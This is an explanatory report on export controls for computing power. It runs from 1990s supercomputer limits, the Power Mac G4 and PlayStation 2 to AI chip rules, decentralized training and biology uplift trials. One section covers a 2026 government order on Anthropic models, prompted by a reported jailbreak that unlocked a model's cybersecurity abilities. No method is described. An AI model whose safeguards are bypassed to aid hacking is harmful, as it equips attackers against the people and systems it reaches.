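The peak rate counts additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional Cray supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The higher weight applies to the machines that could handle the problems clusters handled badly. The formula dropped the sliding discount for networks, and a buyer could still avoid it by linking machines after delivery. The formula also counts only high-precision arithmetic, which suits physical simulation. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia's H100 performs about fifteen times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones.

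The chip rules therefore use another measure, total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, as does one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Lower-scoring chips can still need one, depending on their performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

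The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second limit made some technical sense, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But a designer could escape the rule by bringing either figure below its limit. Nvidia did so with the H800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that designers simply disabled some of the connections.

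The Commerce Department dropped the data-rate criterion in October 2023 because of chips like the H800. It added a performance density criterion to stop buyers from replacing a few restricted chips with a larger number of small, unrestricted ones that were just as powerful together, a workaround that the auditors of 2000 would have recognised.

Designers have continued to build chips up to the limits. A chip with a score between 2,400 and 4,800 can need a licence even at a fairly low density, and Nvidia's H20 scored 2,368, just below that range. The formula did not count the H20's fast memory, but the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales added a ceiling on memory bandwidth. The rules have also caught chips that they were apparently not meant to cover. Manufacturers now add AI circuits to the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, and CSET found 13 Intel processors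 of this kind that appear to need at least an expedited licence for China.

Like MTOPS, total processing performance is a theoretical maximum. CSET points out that reaching it would require perfect cooling, no memory delays and calculations that never depend on one another. A legal threshold needs a number that a manufacturer can calculate before a sale, and that number will always differ from the performance a buyer gets.

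### Remedies considered in 2000

The auditors collected twelve ideas for fixing the controls but did not test whether they would work. Several have since reappeared in the AI debate. The table pairs some of the ideas in *Export Controls* with their closest modern counterparts.

| Idea in 2000 | Main difficulty then | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tag exported computers and monitor them remotely | Needs the buyer's cooperation and is open to tampering | Location checks on chips |
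| Control network parts | Cheap, and made all over the world | The data-rate criterion of 2022, dropped in 2023 |
| Tie the limit to the TOP500 ranking | Follows the technology, whatever the security need | Hooker's threshold that adjusts each year |
| Rate a computer by what the buyer could upgrade it to | Buyers can still link computers after delivery | Adding up performance across linked data centres |
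| Control by memory bandwidth | Still under study | The ceiling in the January 2026 rule |

Under the TOP500 proposal, an exporter might have needed a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the ranking, or to reach its top 250 or top 100. The limit would have risen with the technology, without a new announcement every few months, and officials would have avoided much of the embarrassment of the late 1990s. But whether a computer was controlled would have depended only on its speed relative to other computers, regardless of whether it made any military difference.

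Controlling network parts was the only idea on the list that dealt directly with clustering. Officials and manufacturers thought it close to impossible, because factories in many countries made cheap switches and network cards. They thought controls might work only for the most advanced equipment, which was proprietary and depended on the maker's support. Today's AI data centres use that kind of equipment, so such controls are more practical now than they were for Beowulf clusters.

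Remote monitoring has changed the most. In 2000 it meant attaching a device to a computer and hoping that the buyer would leave it alone. A modern AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key, which makes a location check possible without a separate device. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

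greatest possible distance = 100 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's key. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a location check on exported AI chips. That December, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

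Location checks are aimed at smuggling and cannot show what a chip is training, much as critics objected in 2000 that monitoring could not show what a computer was calculating. The checks also do nothing about chips that are legal where they are, and the clustering problem was entirely about legal hardware.

### Training AI over the internet

Every leading AI model is already trained on a cluster. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in specially built data centres. The chip rules account for this by requiring a licence for each chip above the threshold, however many the buyer wants. To repeat what happened in the 1990s, developers would have to train on large numbers of chips below the threshold. Since few people have thousands of these chips in one building, developers would probably have to link them over the internet.

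The network is a much greater obstacle than it was for a Beowulf cluster in a single room. In the simplest method, each site holds a copy of the model, processes its own batch of text, and then exchanges its proposed changes to the parameters with all the other sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre do this several times per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The approximately 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take some 5,000 years.

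Developers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything. Sites can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants cut the traffic by a factor of more than 146 by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 adjustments and rounding each to two bits. They saved the remainder and added it to later rounds, so that little information was lost.

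Another approach splits the model itself, so that people can take part even if their hardware could never hold a full copy. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model into seven stages and placed them on different participants' machines. The data passing between stages would normally overwhelm a home connection, so they compressed it about a hundredfold. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) also used compression, in an experiment on splitting long texts between machines. Uncompressed training over links of 300 megabits per second was more than 20 times slower than on a data-centre network, but compression made it almost as fast.

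The table compares three training runs conducted over the internet. Lidin and colleagues report the figures for their own run and for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the company Prime Intellect. The figures for Pluralis-8B come from Avraham and colleagues. Compute is calculated using the six-operations rule.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Training compute (operations) | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
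| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 groups at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 data centre |

The largest of these runs is a poor parallel to the clusters of the 1990s. Covenant-72B's participants worked over ordinary internet connections, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are well above the export threshold. INTELLECT-1 also used restricted chips. Both runs show that advanced chips can work together over long distances, but this does little to help buyers who cannot get such chips.

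Pluralis-8B is much closer to a Beowulf cluster. Most of its contributors had consumer GPUs, most of which need no licence. Contributors came and went, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, and the model still learned almost as well as one trained in a data centre. But the run was tiny, and at the same pace the network would need about 40 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and 400 to reach 10^26. By contrast, the clusters that worried the auditors in 2000 were two and a half times the legal limit, at least in theory.

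### The size of the gap

Covenant-72B did about as well as a good 2023 model of its size trained in a data centre. It scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. Internet training was therefore at least two and a half years behind data-centre training, since Llama 2 appeared in July 2023 and the Covenant report in March 2026. The true lag was longer, because Llama 2 was not the best model of its day and Covenant-72B had better training data available.

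At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest finished training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute it estimated for the biggest models. The largest active network, which was then training Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, which suggests a smaller gap, since Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of that amount.

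Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet training projects had increased about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because it thinks volunteers and small companies are unlikely to collect enough chips this decade. It thinks that compression and less frequent exchanges could otherwise support much larger runs.

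Two earlier projects give some idea of how much computing power a distributed network could gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to pass the European threshold. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. However, the owners of Bitcoin equipment earn coins for running it, and it is unclear who would pay on that scale for a model that a data centre could train more efficiently.

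Spreading a run over more sites also wastes some of the compute. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site for the same result. There is no equivalent yet of Livermore's estimate that clustering added 10 to 30 per cent to the cost. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for standard comparisons in dollars and finds that most of the promising results come from models with a few billion parameters.

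### Linked data centres and hidden training

Large companies have a different reason to spread out their training: a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines how a 10-gigawatt training run could be divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google has already trained a smaller, 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the model matched one trained in a single data centre.

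Google's method also deals with breakdowns, which are routine in very large clusters. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which, when one group of chips fails, the others keep working and the failed group catches up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, the system spent 86 per cent of its time on useful work when divided into 16 independent groups, against 40 per cent for the best conventional arrangement. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to improve these techniques, whether or not the volunteer networks succeed.

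A government short of advanced chips could use the same techniques to pool those it has in several places. This could make training harder to find, but it would not give the government any more chips, so it would not do for China what clustering did for buyers in the 1990s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a state that secretly splits a forbidden run among 20 data centres. The state could easily afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites as well as the largest ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that sites are harder to recognise from their network traffic if they exchange data only every half hour or so.

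*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports the most sceptical view, Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling all networked computers. The December 2000 audit supports this argument if ordinary hardware is good enough, but the measurements so far suggest that it is not, at least for training a leading model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats linked company sites and volunteer networks as separate problems for governments. This seems right, because a dozen huge data centres are still easy to see and belong to companies that a government can regulate.

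Even the open networks have relied on central services. In the Pluralis-8B run, a gatekeeper program checked each newcomer's software and assigned the newcomer a place in the network, and the company Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A government could have disrupted either run through one of these companies, whereas the owner of a Beowulf cluster did not depend on any outside company after getting the parts.

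## Products caught by controls, from the Power Mac G4 to Claude Fable 5

The export limits on computers in the 1990s mainly affected servers, but people remember them for a desktop Mac and a games console. Both stories changed as people retold them. The Mac story came up again in June 2026, when the US government used export law to restrict two AI models that customers were already using.

### The Power Mac G4

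Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. Its television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks while a narrator said that "a personal computer has been classified as a weapon by the US government". The narrator added that the Pentagon wanted to keep it out of the wrong hands, and called PCs with Intel's Pentium processors "harmless". Steve Jobs, then Apple's interim chief executive, said "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide".

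Much of what was later written about the Power Mac G4 repeats Apple's advertisement. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* says the Pentagon banned sales in 50 countries. Pessimists Archive adds that the computer was classified as a munition because it exceeded one gigaflop, a threshold it traces to a 1979 law.

The actual rule used MTOPS and treated computers as dual-use goods. *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), gives the terms in force that autumn. The third of the four country tiers had 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. A company had to notify the bureau before selling a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in one of these countries. The bureau passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and if nobody objected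 within ten days, the company could ship without a licence. Military buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and all buyers needed one above 12,300.

The General Accounting Office's November 1999 audit, also titled *Export Controls*, lists manufacturers' estimates for processors on sale that October. The table adds a figure from TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* for a faster G4.

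| Processor | Rating (MTOPS) | Above 2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola G4, 400 MHz | 2,469 | Yes |
| Motorola G4, 450 MHz | 2,775 | Yes |
| AMD Athlon, 700 MHz | 2,130 | Yes |
| Intel Pentium III, 733 MHz | 1,710 | No |
| Two Pentium IIIs, 733 MHz | 3,177 | Yes |

Both G4 ratings come to about 6.17 MTOPS per megahertz, so any G4 faster than about 324 MHz was above the limit. The advertisement was right that a PC with one Pentium III was below it, but PCs with two Pentium IIIs or AMD's new Athlon were above it. The G4 was also not the first personal computer to face export controls, since the IBM PC-XT had needed a licence for export to communist countries until 1985.

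Sellers had to give notice at 2,000 MTOPS, or about two gigaflops if a gigaflop is loosely taken as 1,000 MTOPS, so one gigaflop was not the limit either. Figures for the computer's speed also varied with who calculated them, and Tom's Hardware quotes a range of 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops for the 400 MHz model. The phrase "over 1 billion calculations per second" comes from Apple's advertisement.

Congress had passed the notice requirement less than two years earlier, in November 1997, in response to unlicensed sales like Silicon Graphics' to Chelyabinsk-70.

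### Was the G4 banned?

Between February 1998 and March 1999, companies notified the US government of 938 computers they planned to export to civilian buyers in third-tier countries, a group that included China and Russia. Officials let 828 of them go without a licence, asked for licence applications for 101, and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 applications, they approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office gave these figures at an October 1999 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000).

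The procedure suited servers sold to known customers much better than computers sold in shops. Each notice required almost all the information in a licence application, including the buyer's identity. The seller had to report again after shipping, and the Commerce Department then had to check that the computer was where it was supposed to be. The department had checked only 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal year 1998. Apple had been "unable to market it in more than 50 countries", according to an Associated Press report from May 2000 excerpted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). That account is more accurate than the one Jobs gave.

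Apple may also have held back more than the rule required. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* reported that the G4 was missing when Apple presented its new products in Hong Kong in October 1999, and the article blamed the US government. But the August rule put Hong Kong in the second tier, where sellers could export computers of up to 20,000 MTOPS without a licence or advance notice. Apple may have feared that dealers would resell the machines in mainland China, or it may have had few to spare.

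Before the G4 went on sale, the government had already decided to raise the limits. At a White House briefing on 1 July 1999, published by the Bureau of Export Administration, an official said it was "simply not practical to try to control computers below 6,500 MTOPS", and gave ordinary business servers from IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq as examples. The higher civilian licence limit took effect in August, but the law gave Congress 180 days to review any change to the notice requirement. President Clinton sent Congress the report on that change on 26 July, and the new notice level of 6,500 MTOPS took effect on 23 January 2000.

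The review period was already running and would end in January unless Congress intervened, but David Moody, an Apple marketing director, told Asiaweek that Apple would have to lobby Clinton, who would then have to persuade the Senate. TechJunkie rightly rejects the "weapon" claim but misstates the limit announced in July 1999 as 28,000 MTOPS, a figure that came a year later.

The separate rules for processors made the delay look even odder. In November 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the limit on processors that companies could send without a licence to civilian buyers in countries such as China, from 1,900 to 3,500 MTOPS. For the next eight weeks, a company could send such a buyer G4 processors under this exception, but a finished Mac still needed ten days' notice.

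### The case for the lower line

Gary Milhollin, the campaigner who had testified about the Silicon Graphics sale, told the October hearing that the notice system had worked "brilliantly". He described how officials had refused Digital Equipment Corporation's application to sell a computer to India's Nuclear Power Corporation, whose reactors produced plutonium outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. Milhollin expected that raising the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS would put at least 100 American computers into military or weapons sites in countries like India and China.

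The machines he had in mind were not much faster than a G4. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for third-tier countries, with an average rating of 3,568. Only 141 of them needed a licence because the buyer or use might be sensitive, but those included 79 of the 113 approved for India. The notice system apparently did identify buyers who worried officials, and to do so the threshold had to be low enough to cover the computers those buyers wanted. These figures don't show whether refusing such buyers slowed any weapons programme.

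The administration's justification was also weak in places. It argued that computers up to the new limits were too widely available to control. The auditors found that export law and regulations defined neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable", and that American companies and their partners still dominated the market. The Defense Department said manufacturers would make four- and eight-processor computers in the millions, but an industry study it had used forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000.

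Those objections mostly concern servers. A desktop Mac was about as widely available as any computer, and a rule based only on speed could not treat it differently from a server with the same rating. Officials had concluded before the launch that they could not control machines this fast, so the G4 case is evidence that the procedure for changing the speed threshold was slow. It is not much evidence either way on whether faster computers were useful to weapons designers.

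### Graphics accelerators and the "3-D vector rate"

Export rules also measured graphics hardware by its "3-D vector rate", the number of short lines in three-dimensional space that it could draw in a second. A rule in the Federal Register (1994) used a level of 3 million in a provision on exports to China.

In November 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the limit for a civilian licence exception from 10 million to 75 million vectors per second. The exception covered civilian buyers and uses in countries such as China and Russia. The bureau's *Expansion of License Exception CIV Eligibility for “Microprocessors” Controlled by ECCN 3A001* (2000) raised the limit to 100 million the following June, less than seven months after the first increase.

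The basic control level remained at 3 million until April 2001, when the bureau raised it to 200 million to carry out a decision by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (Federal Register, 2001). The bureau also dropped the civilian exception, whose level was now below the control level. It cited "rapid technological advances and controllability factors" but did not name a military task that required 200 million vectors per second.

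The same rule raised the limit on equipment for connecting computers from 80 megabytes to 1.25 gigabytes per second, so regulators in 2001 were still controlling the fastest links between machines. The first AI chip rule later took a similar approach, covering only chips that could exchange data quickly.

The vector rate was a reasonable measure for a device that only drew pictures, but it did not measure the general parallel arithmetic that later made GPUs useful for AI. Limits on that rate are therefore only a partial precedent for the chip rules, which also applied to graphics hardware but for a different ability.

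### The PlayStation 2

Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000 and sold 1.4 million within weeks. In mid-April Japanese newspapers reported that the Trade Ministry would require special permits to export it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* repeated the newspapers' explanation that the console processed high-quality images quickly, as a missile guidance system does. In one common kind of guidance system, an operator steers the missile using pictures from its camera. Sony confirmed the special export rules but would not comment on military uses.

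Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of goods with possible military uses. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveller could take one out of Japan but needed a licence for two. The newspaper *Asahi* reported that the maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. Sony expected to get its licence for the American and European launches that autumn.

Hong (2000) reported in *Loosened Controls* that the ministry had first required a permit in early March because of the console's encryption technology. It added the weapons restriction in April, then reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and moved to simplify the procedure. Hong's article appeared on 18 April, two days after the newspaper reports that had caused the stir.

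A guidance system needs to process images quickly, but it also needs sensors, software and steering controls, none of which a console provides. The ministry changed its procedure quickly, which suggests that it never regarded sales to American and European families as a serious danger. Japan's rule covered exports to close allies, whereas the American computer rules depended heavily on the destination.

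### The 4,000 consoles for Iraq

Later in 2000, a story spread that Saddam Hussein's government was buying PlayStation 2s to build a military computer. Out-Law, a legal news site, attributed the story to a leaked report from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The report apparently said that 4,000 consoles had reached Iraq in three months and that they might be able to control missiles or unmanned aircraft. United Nations sanctions barred computer hardware from Iraq but did not cover games consoles.

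Out-Law also reported a rebuttal from an unnamed source close to British intelligence, who had told the news site ZDNet UK that the idea was "complete cobblers". The source said Iraq had plenty of ordinary PCs and that combining consoles into a supercomputer was very unlikely to work. Both sides of the story came from anonymous or leaked sources, although Out-Law said the FBI and US customs were investigating. Out-Law also wrote that Japan had classified the console as "a military weapon", an exaggeration much like the one in Apple's advertisement.

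The practical objections were strong. Demand for the console far exceeded supply at its release, and some American buyers bid up to $1,000 on eBay. Researchers who later built a cluster from the consoles depended on Sony's Linux Kit, which came out after the console and gave programmers direct access to the processor's fast vector units. An Iraqi team in 2000 would have had to get that access without the kit, then connect thousands of machines and write software for them. The team could have done much the same with PCs and free software.

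### What console clusters could do

In May 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois announced that it was running 70 PlayStation 2s as a cluster. NCSA's *Playing the supercomputer game* (2003) describes an ordinary Ethernet network, Sony's Linux Kit and standard software for exchanging messages and sharing out jobs among the machines. The center's director, Dan Reed, knew of no earlier attempt to build a large Linux cluster from the consoles. The researchers still had to improve its speed and adapt scientific programs to run on it.

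The cluster shows that the British source was too dismissive about whether the consoles could work together, but it does not make the Iraq story much more plausible. NCSA had one of the world's more experienced supercomputing teams and the software Sony had supplied, yet it connected fewer than 2 per cent as many consoles as Iraq was supposed to have.

The military use came later, with a newer console. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, completed the Condor Cluster, built mainly from PlayStation 3s. Official accounts of its size differ. Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, counts 1,716 consoles, while Littell (2010), in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, counts 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors. Littell also describes 84 server processors, each coordinating 22 consoles, which would make 1,848. These totals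 equal 78, 80 and 84 groups of 22, so the accounts may differ in how many groups they include.

Condor also contained 168 GPUs and performed about 500 trillion operations per second. Its director, Mark Barnell, estimated that it was the world's 35th or 36th fastest computer. It cost about $2 million. Graham reports that the cheapest comparable machines cost $50 million to $80 million, but Littell's figure of a 10- to 20-fold saving implies $20 million to $40 million. Barnell said that the laboratory chose the hardware for particular applications, and that many of the fastest supercomputers were more general.

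The laboratory planned to use Condor to sharpen radar images, recognise patterns and study AI. One program read 20 pages of text per second and could reconstruct sentences with about 99.9 per cent accuracy when 20 to 30 per cent of the characters had been removed. So the Japanese ministry had some reason to associate games hardware with military image processing. But Condor filled a laboratory, and its work there does not show that a single console could guide a missile.

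### The RTX 4090

In October 2023, a performance limit again caught consumer graphics hardware. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that launched at $1,599, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule had not covered the card because the rule also tested how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and the RTX 4090 was too slow. When the Commerce Department dropped that test to catch the H800, it caught the RTX 4090 as well.

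The department had tried to spare gamers. It exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. For faster consumer chips, it created an exception that let a company notify the department and wait for its answer instead of applying for a full licence. This procedure resembled the ten-day notice of 1999 and was just as awkward for a product sold in shops.

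Nvidia responded by releasing a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, around the turn of the year. It has about 11 per cent fewer active processing cores and scores about 4,700. In January 2025 Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 D, which kept the graphics cores of the standard RTX 5090 but did AI arithmetic more slowly. Designers could now reduce the performance that the rule measured and keep most of what gamers paid for, which Apple could not have done with a G4. A buyer who wanted AI computing could still get nearly 90 per cent of an RTX 4090's score from each card and make up the rest by buying more cards.

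### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was built on Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to block Mythos's most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it had to turn off both models for everyone, though its other models remained available.

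According to Anthropic, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and unlocked the model's cybersecurity abilities in only one instance. It added that the same technique could unlock similar abilities in other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

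Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It said applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. The company had a commercial interest in describing the jailbreak as minor, and the letter did not identify the evidence officials had seen.

Some commentators suspected other motives. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their military use. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain.

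### Is using a model an export?

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal route. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department can do this without first adding the product to its public control list. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users from a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. However, the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

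The harder question was whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used Fable. The user sent a request and received an answer from the model running on Anthropic's computers, but never received the weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the technology is released, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

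The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with recovering source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run. Recovering source code this way is possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison probably understates the problem, because distillation is already a common way to train smaller models. But the reported jailbreak raised a different worry, that someone would use Fable itself for hacking.

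A theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein fits that worry better. He suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves, without identifying any such answers or items. The order was probably easiest to defend for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights transfers the technology.

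The ordinary control list had no entry for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created one, but the Trump administration had abandoned it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable was informational material, a category protected from some other federal trade restrictions.

The government began to back down before the end of the month. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured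 Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### The Mac and the model

Tom's Hardware retold the G4 story under the heading "History repeating" and named Fable as the latest controversy. Both restrictions applied dual-use export law to a commercial product, both were short, and marketing affected how people understood them. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on X that when a company calls its product a munition in all its press releases, "eventually a government takes you at your word". But Apple was joking about a restriction that already existed, while Anthropic had argued, before the government acted, that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly.

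The table sets out some of the differences.

| | Power Mac G4 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for restriction | Rated above 2,000 MTOPS | Reported way around Fable's safeguards |
| Form of the rule | Published, for all makers | Confidential letter to one company |
| Buyers or users affected | Depended on country and type of buyer | Foreign nationals everywhere |
| Length | 145 days from launch | 18 days |
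| How it ended | Scheduled rise in the limit | Talks between company and government |

The 1999 rule was crude but predictable. Apple could calculate the G4's rating before the launch, look up the threshold and find out when it would change. The 2026 order gave Anthropic nothing comparable to plan around. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order also treated similar products differently, whereas the MTOPS rule at least applied to Apple and AMD in the same way.

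On the other hand, a successful jailbreak is much closer to misuse than a speed rating is. Like the tests Heim and Koessler wanted, the June order was based on what a model could do, but officials had no published test or agreed measure for judging how serious the jailbreak was. The scale Anthropic promised to develop would supply part of what was missing.

The two products also differ in what a government can do after the sale. Once a G4 was sold, neither Apple nor the Commerce Department could disable it. Anthropic ran Fable on computers it controlled, so it could withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of users in one evening. It could not have done that if it had published the model's weights.

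## Trials, tests and incidents of AI misuse

To find out how much a fast computer had helped American weapons designers, Goodman and colleagues had to ask the engineers to imagine doing the work on a slower one. AI researchers can instead run an experiment in which they recruit people new to a task, give some of them an AI model and the rest only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. They call the difference uplift. Testers can also have a model attack a simulated company network. Since September 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen enough real AI-assisted attacks to describe a trend.

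### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has had the most trials because many people fear that a chatbot could replace years of laboratory training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that fear in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

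Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

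The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

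The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial this size would probably have missed a moderate benefit, although many people took the headline result as proof that AI does not help novices.

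The secondary results suggest a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a gap that chance would produce about six times in a hundred. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

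Forecasters had expected much more of both the novices and the AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish.

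### Bad advice or clumsy hands

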